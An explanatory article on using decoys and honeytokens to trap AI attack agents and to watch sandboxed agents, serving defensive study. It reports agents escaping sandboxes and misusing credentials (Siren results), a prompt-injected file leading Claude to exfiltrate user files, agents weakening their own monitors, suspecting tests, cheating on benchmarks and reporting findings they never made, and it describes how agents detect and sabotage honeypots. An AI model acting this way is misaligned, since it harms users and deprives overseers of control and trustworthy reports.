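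NebuSec's public decoy falls between these two approaches. According to Marc David, it collects basic information and then disconnects. This does less harm than taking the attacker's keys or deleting files, but it still runs code on a machine without the owner's consent, so it may be unlawful. The sponsors of the failed US bill seem to have had the same doubt, since they included a separate exemption for code that only sends back information about a thief's location.

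For most companies, a fake credential is the better choice. If an alert suggests the attacker's machine holds valuable evidence, the company can give its address and the time of the alert to the police or the hosting provider, who may have the legal power to seize or disconnect the machine.

### How isolation blunts the method

An attacker can defend against these traps by changing the harness, even if the model keeps opening dangerous files. @IT lists the changes that NebuSec recommends to developers of such agents:

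- Run each task in a disposable sandbox and delete it afterwards.
- Keep model keys, database passwords and other secrets out of that sandbox.
- Open files from the target without full privileges.
- Block connections to anything outside the agreed target.
- Share warnings between workers at once, and stop them all if necessary.

If an agent opens a booby-trapped backup in such a sandbox, the defender's code still runs, but it finds no keys and cannot reach the database or the other workers. When the task ends, the harness deletes the sandbox and the defender loses the connection. To get further, the defender would need another flaw that let the code escape the sandbox.

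Isolation protects the attacker's secrets better than it prevents detection. The sandbox has to allow traffic to the target so that the agent can attack it, so the defender's code can usually send a message back to the decoy, showing that somebody opened the file. The code could also falsify the results that the worker returns, which might mislead the agent's later planning.

None of these changes requires a better model, and since ARTEX's code is public, criminals can make them as easily as honest testers can. Testers still have good reason to make them, because criminals can set the same traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in which a malicious web server used its replies to hijack an AI testing agent. A tester whose agent keeps several clients' passwords in one container could lose all of them to a single hostile website.

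## Using traps to watch a sandbox

AI agents can leave their assigned bounds without any help from an attacker, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers usually try to prevent this with a sandbox, but a sandbox also makes the agent harder to watch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Cowork, a desktop product in which Claude runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system. Customers' security teams asked why their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators fetch a log of events afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. A trap can partly make up for this, because its alarm can sit outside the sandbox and go off when the agent touches something it should not be able to reach.

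### Where to put the traps

A good place for a decoy is just outside the sandbox. Suppose a company runs an agent in a container where it can see only one project folder on the machine. The company can put a file of fake passwords elsewhere on that machine and set an alarm to go off if any of the agent's processes tries to read it. If the container works properly, the agent cannot see the file, so an alarm means that the agent has escaped through a hole in the sandbox. A lack of alarms does not show that the sandbox is secure, since the agent may never have tried to leave.

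Inside the sandbox, a defender can also plant credentials that the task never needs. Cowork keeps the user's real credentials in the host computer's password store, outside the virtual machine, so an agent should have no use for a key it finds inside. Reading the key is weak evidence of an attack, because an agent looking for a configuration error may open every settings file. Trying the key is stronger evidence, although the legitimate agent in Ghifiardi's test also tried it.

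Traps also belong on network routes that should be closed, since agents often get out that way. In most of the 2026 incidents listed by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, the agent used network access that somebody had given it for the task or left open by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox. A defender can put a decoy server at an address that the firewall should block, so that a single connection shows the route is open.

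These traps miss an agent that misuses a permitted route. An outside report showed Anthropic how this could happen in Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The program that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic, which the product must contact to work. A decoy server would not have raised an alarm. Anthropic fixed the problem with a program inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and allows only those that carry the machine's own access token.

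### Why contact is poor evidence of motive

Contact with a decoy outside the boundary shows that the agent has gone beyond its scope, but several very different causes can lead to it:

- The agent may be trying too hard to finish its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox for this reason. Eric Brandwine of AWS, quoted in Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (in Czech), has noticed that agents with impossible tasks start to break out of sandboxes and look for other keys.
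- It may be obeying a user who has been tricked. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked routine but told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.
- Somebody may have tampered with the model or the software around it. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that such an agent gives the same outward sign as the others, because it uses resources that nobody directed it to use.
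- It may have false information about where it is. Three Claude models broke into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity tests. They had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that a misunderstanding with the testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet.

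By Bayes' rule, an agent touching a trap helps to distinguish two causes only if one makes that much more likely than the other. Suppose an over-eager agent would take a fake key 80% of the time, and an agent secretly working against its developer would take it 90% of the time. If the odds that an agent was working against its developer rather than over-eager were 1 to 1,000 before it took the key, they are about 1 to 890 afterwards.

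Even full transcripts may not settle the matter quickly. Anthropic found that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment in any of the three breaches. It later named its own poor operational security and two faults in the models, which eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes as "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

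The choice of bait can make an alarm a little more informative. An agent repairing a database has an obvious reason to take a database password, whether or not it is allowed to, but no obvious reason to take a key to the system that monitors it. Contact with the monitoring key would be more worrying, though a tricked user or a confused model could still cause it.

### Connecting a honeytoken to an automatic stop

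A company has an advantage over its own agents that it lacks over an intruder's, which is that it can control what reaches the model. Anthropic makes use of this in its honeytoken study of 3 December 2026, which combines honeytokens with inference hooks to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. An inference hook is a checkpoint on the text that is about to enter a model's context. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes how it works:

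1. A user sends a prompt, or a tool returns a result, such as the contents of a file.
2. Before Claude sees this text, Anthropic's system sends it to a security server that the customer has chosen.
3. The server replies "allow" or "deny".
4. Claude goes ahead only if the server has allowed the request.

Anthropic released the feature in August 2026 as a way for companies to keep confidential data away from Claude. Levi (2026) argues in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* that this description is too narrow, because a company can use the same checkpoint to enforce other rules. For example, it could stop any run in which a honeytoken appears. The defender knows exactly what the decoy contains, so the server does not need a second AI model to judge whether the agent's behaviour looks suspicious.

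The hook checks a tool's result after the tool has run. If an agent opens a file containing a fake key, the server can keep the key from the model. But if the agent deletes a database, the server receives only the confirmation, after the data is gone. The alarm therefore has to come before the harmful step, which is a reason to put decoys where an agent will find them early.

The server could also act on an alarm from elsewhere. When AWS logs the use of a fake key, the program watching the log can signal the server to deny all further requests from the agent's session. This would catch an agent that used the key through a script without ever printing it, but only after the use appears in the log. Zeltser gives delays of 2 to 30 minutes for Canarytokens' AWS keys, enough time for an agent that takes ten seconds per step to complete between 12 and 180 more steps.

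According to Teleskope, which sells data-security software, the hooks at release could not block the model's own replies, did not pass on raw images, and did not cover Claude when customers reached it through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Developers of custom agents often use those routes and would have to build a similar check into their own harness. A company also has to decide whether, when its security server fails, requests go through unchecked, which removes the protection, or are blocked, which stops every agent in the company.

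### How often the stop would be wrong

How often a decoy inside the sandbox stops a legitimate run depends heavily on which action triggers the alarm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and the agent exceeds its scope in ten of them. If the alarm goes off when an agent reads a fake key, it catches eight of the ten, but one in 1,000 ordinary tasks also reads the key by accident. The company then stops about 18 runs a day, and only eight of those stops are correct. If the alarm goes off only when an agent tries to use the key, it might catch only six of the ten. But if just one in 10,000 ordinary tasks also tries the key, the company stops about seven runs a day, and six of those stops are correct.

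These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. Anthropic's hooks have a shadow mode for this purpose, in which they check every request but always allow it. If 3,000 ordinary runs in shadow mode produced no false alarms, the true rate would probably be no more than about 0.1%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day could still wrongly stop ten of them daily, so it might want a longer trial before letting the hook stop anything.

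### Siren

Anthropic has also used bait to test how its models behave before release. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives Claude routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. They built 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found flaw, such as a configuration error. The French technology site Clubic explains that the flaws were easy so that the test would measure Claude's willingness to use them rather than its skill.

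In each scenario, Claude gets an ordinary maintenance task, which is sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. The bait is a login credential, a file or a fake web service. Some messages tell Claude to search everywhere or stress that the job is urgent, but none permits it to leave. If it leaves, it ends up in a second, properly secured sandbox with no connection to the real world, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports.

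Anthropic ran more than 1,700 scenarios with six models and without the safeguards of its commercial products. Clubic gives these results for misuse, meaning use of the bait that no reasonable reading of the task would permit:

| Model | Scenarios with misuse |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The four newest models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Some news reports mistook the lowest figures for the rate at which these models tried to get out. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (in Chinese), explains that Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach something outside, using it, and using it without any reasonable authorisation.

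This distinction affects where a defender should set the alarm. Comparing the two ranges suggests that only about 2% to 8% of the scenarios in which the newest models reached outside ended in misuse. An alarm that stopped the run at the first look would therefore have ended a fifth to a third of all runs, and more than nine in ten of those would not have led to misuse. Stopping at the first look would have made much more sense with Mythos 5.

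In a typical case of misuse, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, convinced that its task allowed this. O'Rahilly and Kaviani take this as a sign that the model puts its task before security. But they had chosen bait that would help with the task, so it could hardly have revealed much else, and an agent with some other aim might have ignored it.

Siren's percentages do not estimate how often Claude misbehaves in real work. The researchers deliberately made the sandboxes weak and the bait attractive, and most real tasks have neither. Anthropic was also testing its own models.

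### What suspicion does to a low rate

Clubic reports that the four newest models mentioned a possible test in their written reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest. The figures for the two older models were 29% and 36%. The researchers do not know whether the newer models were careful because of their training or because they thought somebody was watching.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misuses the bait when it suspects a test. Then all the misuse happens in the remaining scenarios, and

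misuse rate without suspicion = overall misuse rate ÷ (1 − share of scenarios with suspicion)

The worst figures for the newest models are 1.6% misuse and 67% suspicion, which give a misuse rate without suspicion of about 4.8%. That is three times the published figure but still far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5, so the suspicion that the models stated cannot explain most of the improvement.

A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. For hidden suspicion to explain the whole gap, a model with a 1.6% misuse rate would have to suspect a test in all but about 6% of scenarios, and misuse the bait in those remaining scenarios as often as Mythos 5 does. That seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out from the written reasoning alone.

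Suspicion could also push the rate up, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may conclude that breaking a rule harms nobody. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) (in Russian) quotes O'Rahilly as saying that other experiments at Anthropic suggested this, and that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. If so, Siren's rates could overstate how much misuse to expect in real work.

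The direct way to find out is to change how real a situation looks and nothing else. Anthropic did this by editing a transcript from one of the three breaches to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so belief in a simulation did not fully explain its behaviour in that situation. This test used a single transcript and an older model, and the newest models may respond differently.

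Until there are more tests of this kind, it is safest to treat a low rate in Siren as good evidence that one model improves on another, but weak evidence of how any one model behaves in ordinary use. Decoys in everyday sandboxes can provide some evidence of ordinary behaviour, because the agent is doing real work there, with no testers' messages urging it on. An agent may still suspect a test if a fake key looks out of place.

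### Telling the agent its limits

An agent may cross a boundary because nobody told it where the boundary was. In one version of Siren, O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and six rules to Claude's instructions. One rule forbade Claude from reading files on the host machine outside its workspace. Another required it to stop and notify someone if the task needed access it did not have.

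With these instructions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The newest four did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter. Given a drop of at least 68%, Mythos 5 must have done so in roughly three-quarters of scenarios without the rules. Much of the newer models' apparent rule-breaking therefore probably came from uncertainty about the rules, while Mythos 5 often reached outside even when given them.

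Clear rules also make a trap's alarm easier to interpret. If an agent reads a file outside its workspace after being told not to, it probably did not do so out of ignorance of the rule. A defender can tell the agent where the boundary is without mentioning the decoys beyond it.

The researchers also gave Claude a tool for reporting a hole in the sandbox to the people who run it. This cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. When the researchers added a second tool that showed whether another model had already reported the hole, the newest models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. An agent that reports a hole has done what its owner would want, so a defender should check for a report before treating an alarm as misconduct.

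A further measure, called auto mode, uses a separate classifier to check each command against the user's request before it runs. When Anthropic replayed the cases of misuse, auto mode blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of them. The researchers had tuned it on those same cases, so the figure is probably too high. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says that auto mode catches about 83% of over-eager actions, which may be closer to what a company should expect. In the Siren test, auto mode checked only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the check. A decoy file could raise an alarm in some of the cases that auto mode misses.

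With all three measures in place, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. However, two of the models' completion rates fell by about nine percentage points on tasks they could have finished without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic still tells users to configure and patch the sandbox properly, since the measures only make an escape less likely.

### Silent alarms and alarms that end the run

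An alarm can silently alert the defender, or it can interrupt the agent. Interrupting limits the damage but also shows the agent that something is guarded. In November 2026 the AI security lab Irregular found that agents often got past a tripwire if they could see its feedback, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*.

The worst option is therefore for an inference hook to block a decoy but let the run continue, because the agent learns that something is missing and still has time to look for another way. A defender should usually either let the decoy through and record the contact, or end the run. Letting the decoy through does no harm by itself, because a fake key doesn't give access to anything.

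Alarms should be silent when an agent only lists or reads a decoy and can't do serious damage before a person responds. Siren's results suggest that newer models will often look at a decoy without misusing anything, and a silent alarm lets the defender see what the agent does next. The user also doesn't have to approve every suspicious step. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, and became less attentive to each one as the number grew.

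Somebody still has to act on a silent alarm. TechRadar's article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, notes that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that it went undetected for 72 days. The article also recommends keeping records out of the agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitors. The best record of a decoy key is therefore the one AWS keeps, since the agent cannot edit it.

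An alarm should end the run when the next step could do harm that nobody can undo. Suppose stopping a run wastes $20 of work, and continuing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss from continuing is $100, so the company should stop even if most of its stops turn out to be unnecessary. By this standard, three kinds of contact justify an immediate stop outside a secured test:

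- The agent tries a decoy credential. The next one it finds may be real.
- It connects through a network route that should be closed. The sandbox has then already failed, and other people's systems may be within reach.
- It touches a decoy that imitates the monitoring system or its logs. If it went on to change the real ones, later alarms might never arrive.

A defender should stop the agent from outside the sandbox, in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In Cowork, the virtual machine has its own access token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's other work. After cancelling such a token, a defender can leave the reason out of any notes the next run will read, then fix the security hole before starting another agent in the same sandbox.

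## Testing a trap against an attacker that expects it

If traps become common, the people who run attack agents will expect them and can warn their agents. A warning may help an agent avoid a decoy, but it may also slow the agent down by making it distrust real targets. Researchers measured the effect of such warnings on people before they tested it on models.

### Warned and unwarned people

In the Tularosa study, 130 professional penetration testers attacked a test network, either with decoys or without them. For each version, the researchers warned some participants that there might be deception and did not warn the rest. One of the four groups was therefore looking for decoys that did not exist. Comparing that group with the unwarned group that also faced no decoys shows the effect of the warning alone.

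According to the summary in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), warned participants made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably tell which machines were decoys. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) points out that most things on a network are real, so attackers tend to assume that decoys are real too, even when they see evidence against it. The warning probably had its effect because attackers who expect decoys can no longer save time by making this assumption and have to check the real machines as well.

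Tracebit has since repeated the experiment with AI agents. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that telling agents about possible decoys sharply cut their success rates, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. As Tracebit admits, defenders can't use this directly because the attacker writes the agent's instructions.

### Models that name a trap and still take it

A different experiment suggests that suspicion hardly protects models from traps. For "Honeyquest for LLMs" (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai reused a questionnaire from *Honeyquest* (2024) that measures how tempting a decoy is without anyone having to build it. Each question shows a snapshot of a system, such as a list of files or part of a web server's log. The participant marks the lines that look worth attacking and those that look like traps. The 47 people in the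 original study, 35 security professionals and 12 participants in hacking competitions, fell for about 37% of the traps.

Prinos, Brush and Denton gave 174 snapshots to 21 models from ten providers and collected 10,962 answers, which works out at three per model for each snapshot. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Horizon3.ai's white paper on the study, compares how often models and people took the bait:

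| Where the trap was | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Replies from a web server | 84% | 36% |
| Requests to a web server | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

The rates for individual models ran from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a model said in its reasoning that it suspected a trap, it still took the bait 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps far more often than Llama 4 Maverick (in 98% of its reasoning, compared with 10%) but was no better at avoiding them, taking 73% of them while Llama took 68%.

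However, the 73% figure may overstate how often models attack something they think is a trap. In one of the white paper's own examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys and then attacked a third, which it believed was real but was also a trap. The figure may include cases like this. In another example, Opus 4.7 noticed that a server was listed as running absurdly old software, considered that it might be a honeypot, and decided that it was worth probing. That is a reasonable gamble in a questionnaire, where touching a trap has no consequences.

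Models may also have taken more traps partly because they marked more lines overall. They found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. Both groups took traps about as often as they found real weaknesses, so neither was good at telling the two apart. A person who marks few lines will avoid many traps but also miss many real weaknesses.

hrbrmstr adds that each model answered a single fixed prompt, in one turn and without tools or memory. The study therefore measured a model's first impression of a file list. An agent in a real attack can look at the file, think again and move on, and the researchers themselves ask for a follow-up with a full harness.

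The researchers also tested whether traps distract an attacker from real weaknesses. In the original study, people were about 22% less likely to find a real weakness when a decoy was present. Decoys had no such effect on the models, but the models could mark both the decoy and the weakness in the same answer. An agent working inside a decoy server, by contrast, uses up steps that it could have taken on the real server.

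### Agents that know what to look for

Cordeiro and colleagues tested whether an AI attacker could recognise honeypots on running servers. Their agent, also called Rouxii, uses fixed programs to scan a target and send it requests. A language model chooses which programs to run and classifies each service as real or a honeypot. The decoys were three well-known open-source honeypots: Cowrie; Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers; and GasPot, which imitates the gauges on petrol station tanks. The agent was tested with three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, and each model faced 11 combinations of services 12 times.

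In one version of the test, the agent received only the servers' replies. In the other, it also received a list of known clues that give these honeypots away and an explanation of how to interpret them. Everything else was the same. The agent correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%) without the list and 979 (97%) with it.

The clues appeared about equally often in both versions, so the uninformed models usually had the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. They had the most trouble with industrial services, presumably because their training data contains fewer examples. They never recognised Conpot's imitation of Modbus, a common protocol for industrial equipment, in 216 attempts.

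These figures probably overstate the effect of the clues. The instructions included a rule for classifying honeypots, so the test mainly shows that a model can apply a rule written for these three programs. It does not show that the model would recognise an unfamiliar decoy. The test also contained no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored 100% on those services.

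The results for remote logins are more trustworthy because the agent faced both Cowrie and a real server. Without the clues, agents recognised Cowrie in 98 of 144 cases (68%), well above the overall figure of 19%. The clues raised this to 141 of 144 (98%) and reduced false alarms on the real server from 7 of 142 to 1 of 142.

### How both results can be true

Honeyquest for LLMs mostly measured whether models act on a suspicion, and Rouxii mostly measured whether they have the right one. If an agent attacks every decoy that it does not recognise, then

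share of decoys attacked = share not recognised + share recognised × chance of attacking anyway

Rouxii reports both numbers. The informed agents, which had been told that the network contained honeypots, still proposed to attack 21% of the services they identified as honeypots. They would therefore attack about 23% of decoys (3% + 97% × 21%). The uninformed agents proposed to attack 27% of the services they identified as honeypots, so they would attack about 86% of decoys. But if informed agents ignored their suspicions as often as the models in the questionnaire did, they would attack about 74% of decoys despite recognising nearly all of them.

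A model that is poor at acting on its suspicions can still be hard to trap if its operator gives it a reason to avoid traps. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent with a limited budget that must decide, when it suspects a honeypot, whether to continue or skip to another machine. With a detector to guide that decision, the agent used its budget effectively on a test network that mixed real machines with honeypots.

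Rouxii could recognise a honeypot only after sending it requests, so an off-the-shelf honeypot on an internal network can still detect an informed attacker. But it is a poor choice for keeping that attacker busy or studying it, because the attacker may leave after a few requests. A decoy that an agent can recognise without interacting with it, such as a fake cloud key from a well-known account, may not even trigger an alert.

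Defenders can make honeypots harder to recognise by changing default settings and installing updates, but many do neither. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a scan of the internet that identified 7,605 honeypots from each one's reply to a single packet. Their owners had not updated 27% of them for 31 months.

An informed attacker may also sabotage a honeypot instead of leaving. Cordeiro and colleagues gave Rouxii tools for this, and the informed agents used them in 655 of 663 cases. One attack made Conpot stop responding and left no trace in its log. The server still accepted connections, so a check that it was online would have missed the problem. A safer test is to send the decoy a normal request from time to time and check that both the reply and the alert arrive.

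### The arms of a test

A defender who wants to know whether a trap works against an attacker that expects it can borrow the Tularosa design and add two arms in which the real weakness is gone:

| Arm | Real weakness | Traps | Attacker warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Open | No | No |
| Warning only | Open | No | Yes |
| Traps only | Open | Yes | No |
| Traps and warning | Open | Yes | Yes |
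| Hardened | Fixed | No | Yes |
| Hardened with traps | Fixed | Yes | Yes |

Each comparison should change only one thing. Suppose the attack succeeds in 80% of baseline runs, 60% with only a warning, 30% with only traps and 50% with both. Someone who compared the last figure with the baseline would credit the traps with a reduction of 30 percentage points, but the warning alone accounts for 20 of those. The traps reduced success by only 10 points against a warned attacker, compared with 50 against an unwarned one.

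Comparing the two hardened arms shows whether the traps are still worth having after the defender has made the obvious repair. The defender should leave at least one other weakness open in both arms, because otherwise the repair alone may prevent every theft, as it did in Ghifiardi's comparison.

In Roh and colleagues' study, every attacker, including those facing no defence, was warned to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them against how the application behaved. Opus 4.8's instructions named debugging pages, backup files and leaked credentials as examples. The defence's good results are more impressive because they did not depend on a naive attacker. But the study had no unwarned attackers for comparison, so it is unclear how much the warning helped or harmed the attackers.

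The augmented version in the same study added both a language model and new router rules. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with the static version therefore cannot show what the language model contributed.

A test also needs runs with innocent users, such as a coding assistant doing an ordinary repair near the traps, to measure false alarms.

### Choosing the attackers

A one-line warning that decoys may exist does fairly little to prepare the attacking agent in a test. A determined operator could buy the same decoy product, read its documentation and test an agent on it for a week. The defender should therefore give the test agent whatever an outsider could find out, including any published research on recognising that kind of decoy. The agent should not receive the location of the traps or any secret value that the defender could keep from a real intruder.

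The attacker should also be able to learn from failure. A defender can give each new run the notes from the last one and count how many attempts the attacker needs to succeed. These runs have to be separate from the main comparison, where every attempt should start with no knowledge of earlier ones.

Traps can affect models very differently, so it is important to test several. With all nine of Tracebit's context bombs in place, four models failed in all 40 of their runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 8 of 10. The average success rate across all seven models was 19%, which is far below Astra's and doesn't show that four models never succeeded. A defender should report the results for each model and give the most weight to the strongest attacker.

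At least one of the models should have no safety training or have had its refusals removed. Otherwise, a run may end because the model objects to hacking in general, and the defender may wrongly credit the trap. The wording of the task also affects whether a model refuses. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the models they tested refuse openly offensive instructions in isolation, but carried out nearly all the sabotage that Rouxii offered them when the task was described as an authorised penetration test.

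Tracebit's October results exclude runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the model's provider or a technical failure. This prevents a model's general reluctance from making the traps look effective. But a trap can also cause a refusal, and excluding those runs would hide part of its effect. The simplest solution is to publish the number of excluded runs in each arm and calculate the result both with and without them.

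A company seriously interested in the answer could afford a full test. Running each of four models 20 times in each of six arms takes 480 runs. Tracebit paid an average of $5.55 in model costs per Astra run with ordinary decoys and $21.77 per run with all nine context bombs. If half the runs cost the lower amount and half the higher, the total is about $6,600, not counting cloud servers or the staff time to build the test.

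### Checking that the attacker could have succeeded

An agent that fails against a trap may have been unable to carry out the attack even without it. The baseline arm is the main check for this, but the defender must also confirm that the attack is possible at all. Roh and colleagues wrote a working exploit for each of their 20 new applications and ran it through the same restricted connection that the agent would use. They also checked that their software for judging success did not report a success before the attack began.

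They then sorted the applications by difficulty before any agent had tried them. When the applications had no defence, ARTEX compromised all six easy ones, six of the eight medium ones and three of the six hard ones. A failed attack on a hard application is therefore weaker evidence that a trap works than a failed attack on an easy one.

In the defended arms, ARTEX's successful exploits against the isolated copies also showed that ARTEX could still attack the application.

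Rouxii gives an example of what can go wrong without such a check. Cordeiro and colleagues also ran PentestGPT, which correctly identified only 106 of the 1,008 honeypots, or 11%. But it reached a verdict on just 382, and it identified 28% of those. For many of the rest, it used general-purpose tools that didn't support the industrial protocols, and it waited for replies that never came. A real industrial controller would probably have delayed it in the same way, so we can learn little about the decoy from the delay.

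Another approach is to run the models without traps first and keep only the tasks they can solve. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests how traps affect AI agents in hacking challenges, limits its analysis to the five challenges the models solved most often. This selection can make a trap look more effective than it is. If a model solves a task half the time and happened to solve it in the first measurement, it will fail about half of the later runs even if the trap does nothing. The defender should therefore choose the tasks with one set of runs and measure the baseline success rate with another set, also without traps.

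*AgentLSD* also shows why extra time and cost are poor evidence of delay. Without traps, successful runs typically took 10 to 30 turns, while failed runs typically took 55 to 80. Any change that makes an agent fail more often will therefore make its average run longer. To find out whether a trap delays a successful attack, the defender has to record when each run first reaches its goal and report the share of all runs that had succeeded by five minutes, ten minutes and so on. Runs that never succeed then count as failures at every point.

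### Recording what happened

Testers should use the target's own logs to judge whether an attack succeeded, because agents' reports are unreliable. In the Rouxii tests, PentestGPT reported findings about 115 services that it had never contacted. In some of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX reported planted secrets as real, so a defender who relied on its reports would have counted failed attacks as successes.

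The agent's transcript still helps explain the result. It may show that the agent recognised a decoy, ran out of time, or never looked in the right place. Any of these could appear in the logs as an attack that failed without touching the trap.

Transcripts can also reveal cheating. NIST, the American standards institute, found agents searching the web for published solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from old competitions. They sometimes copied the secret string they were supposed to obtain by hacking. An agent that does this can complete a task without encountering a trap.

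Roh and colleagues excluded any run in which they found one of five kinds of cheating, such as reading another run's files or searching the web. They adjusted their detection program while one arm was still running, but then stopped changing it and rescored all three arms with the final version. Rescoring changed the verdict on one run. If they had kept adjusting the rules after seeing who won, they could have excluded inconvenient runs without meaning to.

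Small details in the setup can also give a trap away. Roh and colleagues gave their files neutral names and blocked visible file paths that contained words such as "honeypot". But the links to decoys in the static arm contained a label that included ARTEX's name, and this label appeared in 40 of 58 ARTEX transcripts. The label evidently did not help ARTEX, which compromised no real application in that arm. Such a label could still spoil a test of how well an agent recognises decoys.

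### What twenty runs can show

Many of the studies in this field have 10 or 20 runs per condition, and a perfect result from so few runs is weaker than it looks. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is

(1 − p)^n

With a true rate of 16% and 20 runs, this is 0.84^20, or about 3%. A defender who saw no successes in 20 runs would have been lucky, but not so lucky that anyone could rule it out. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating such limits with 95% confidence, gives a simple formula when there are no successes:

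highest plausible success rate = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

Other common methods give between 14% and 17% for 20 runs, so the choice of method matters much less than the number of runs.

If the attacker's true success rate were 16%, an operator who launched ten independent copies would have about an 83% chance of at least one success. Twenty runs without a success therefore do not show that a trap can stop a persistent attacker.

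Small samples also make it hard to compare attacks with and without a trap. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 of 20 runs without a trap and 5 of 20 with it. Even if the trap had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 50% to 25%, the defender would need about 58 runs in each group. Ten runs per group would be plenty to detect a fall from 90% to zero.

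These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be. In the uninformed version of Rouxii, the model Gemma recognised Cowrie in all 48 attempts and recognised no other decoy in 288 attempts. It evidently reached the same answer almost every time, so a defender learns little more from the 288 failures than from a handful. Testing another model or another kind of decoy would have been more informative than repeating the same test.

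For the same reason, results from 20 runs against one network may not hold for the next. A defender with a fixed budget will often learn more from five runs on each of four networks than from 20 runs on one, provided the baseline covers all four.

### Lessons from a test range

*Inside the Tracebit Deception Factory* describes how Tracebit tests traps in AWS. The company can run 120 copies of a simulated corporate environment at once. Its most complex environment imitates a pharmaceutical company, with access roles for its software, operational documents, backups, working code and several routes to sensitive data. Without traps, an agent takes about 15 to 20 minutes to compromise this environment completely.

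Tracebit's early tests produced bad data partly because some agents noticed that the AWS environment they were attacking was fake. Tracebit now uses real AWS accounts and warns against testing on a local setup or a nearly empty account. An agent that recognises an artificial environment may distrust everything in it, including the decoys, or behave differently because it suspects a test, as Anthropic's models may have done in Siren.

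Other agents found access that an earlier agent had left behind, so they could skip part of the attack, including any traps along the way. Tracebit now creates a blank environment for every run. If a harness has a lasting memory, that memory also needs to be cleared between runs, because deleting the target does not delete what the agent remembers about it.

Tracebit also found that agents had completed attacks that its scoring software missed. Capable agents find routes that the designers did not plan, so scoring software that checks only for the expected route will record some successful attacks as failures. If this happens more often in the runs with traps, perhaps because the traps push agents towards unusual routes, the traps will look more effective than they are. It is safer to check whether the agent reached the protected data or gained the forbidden permissions by any route.

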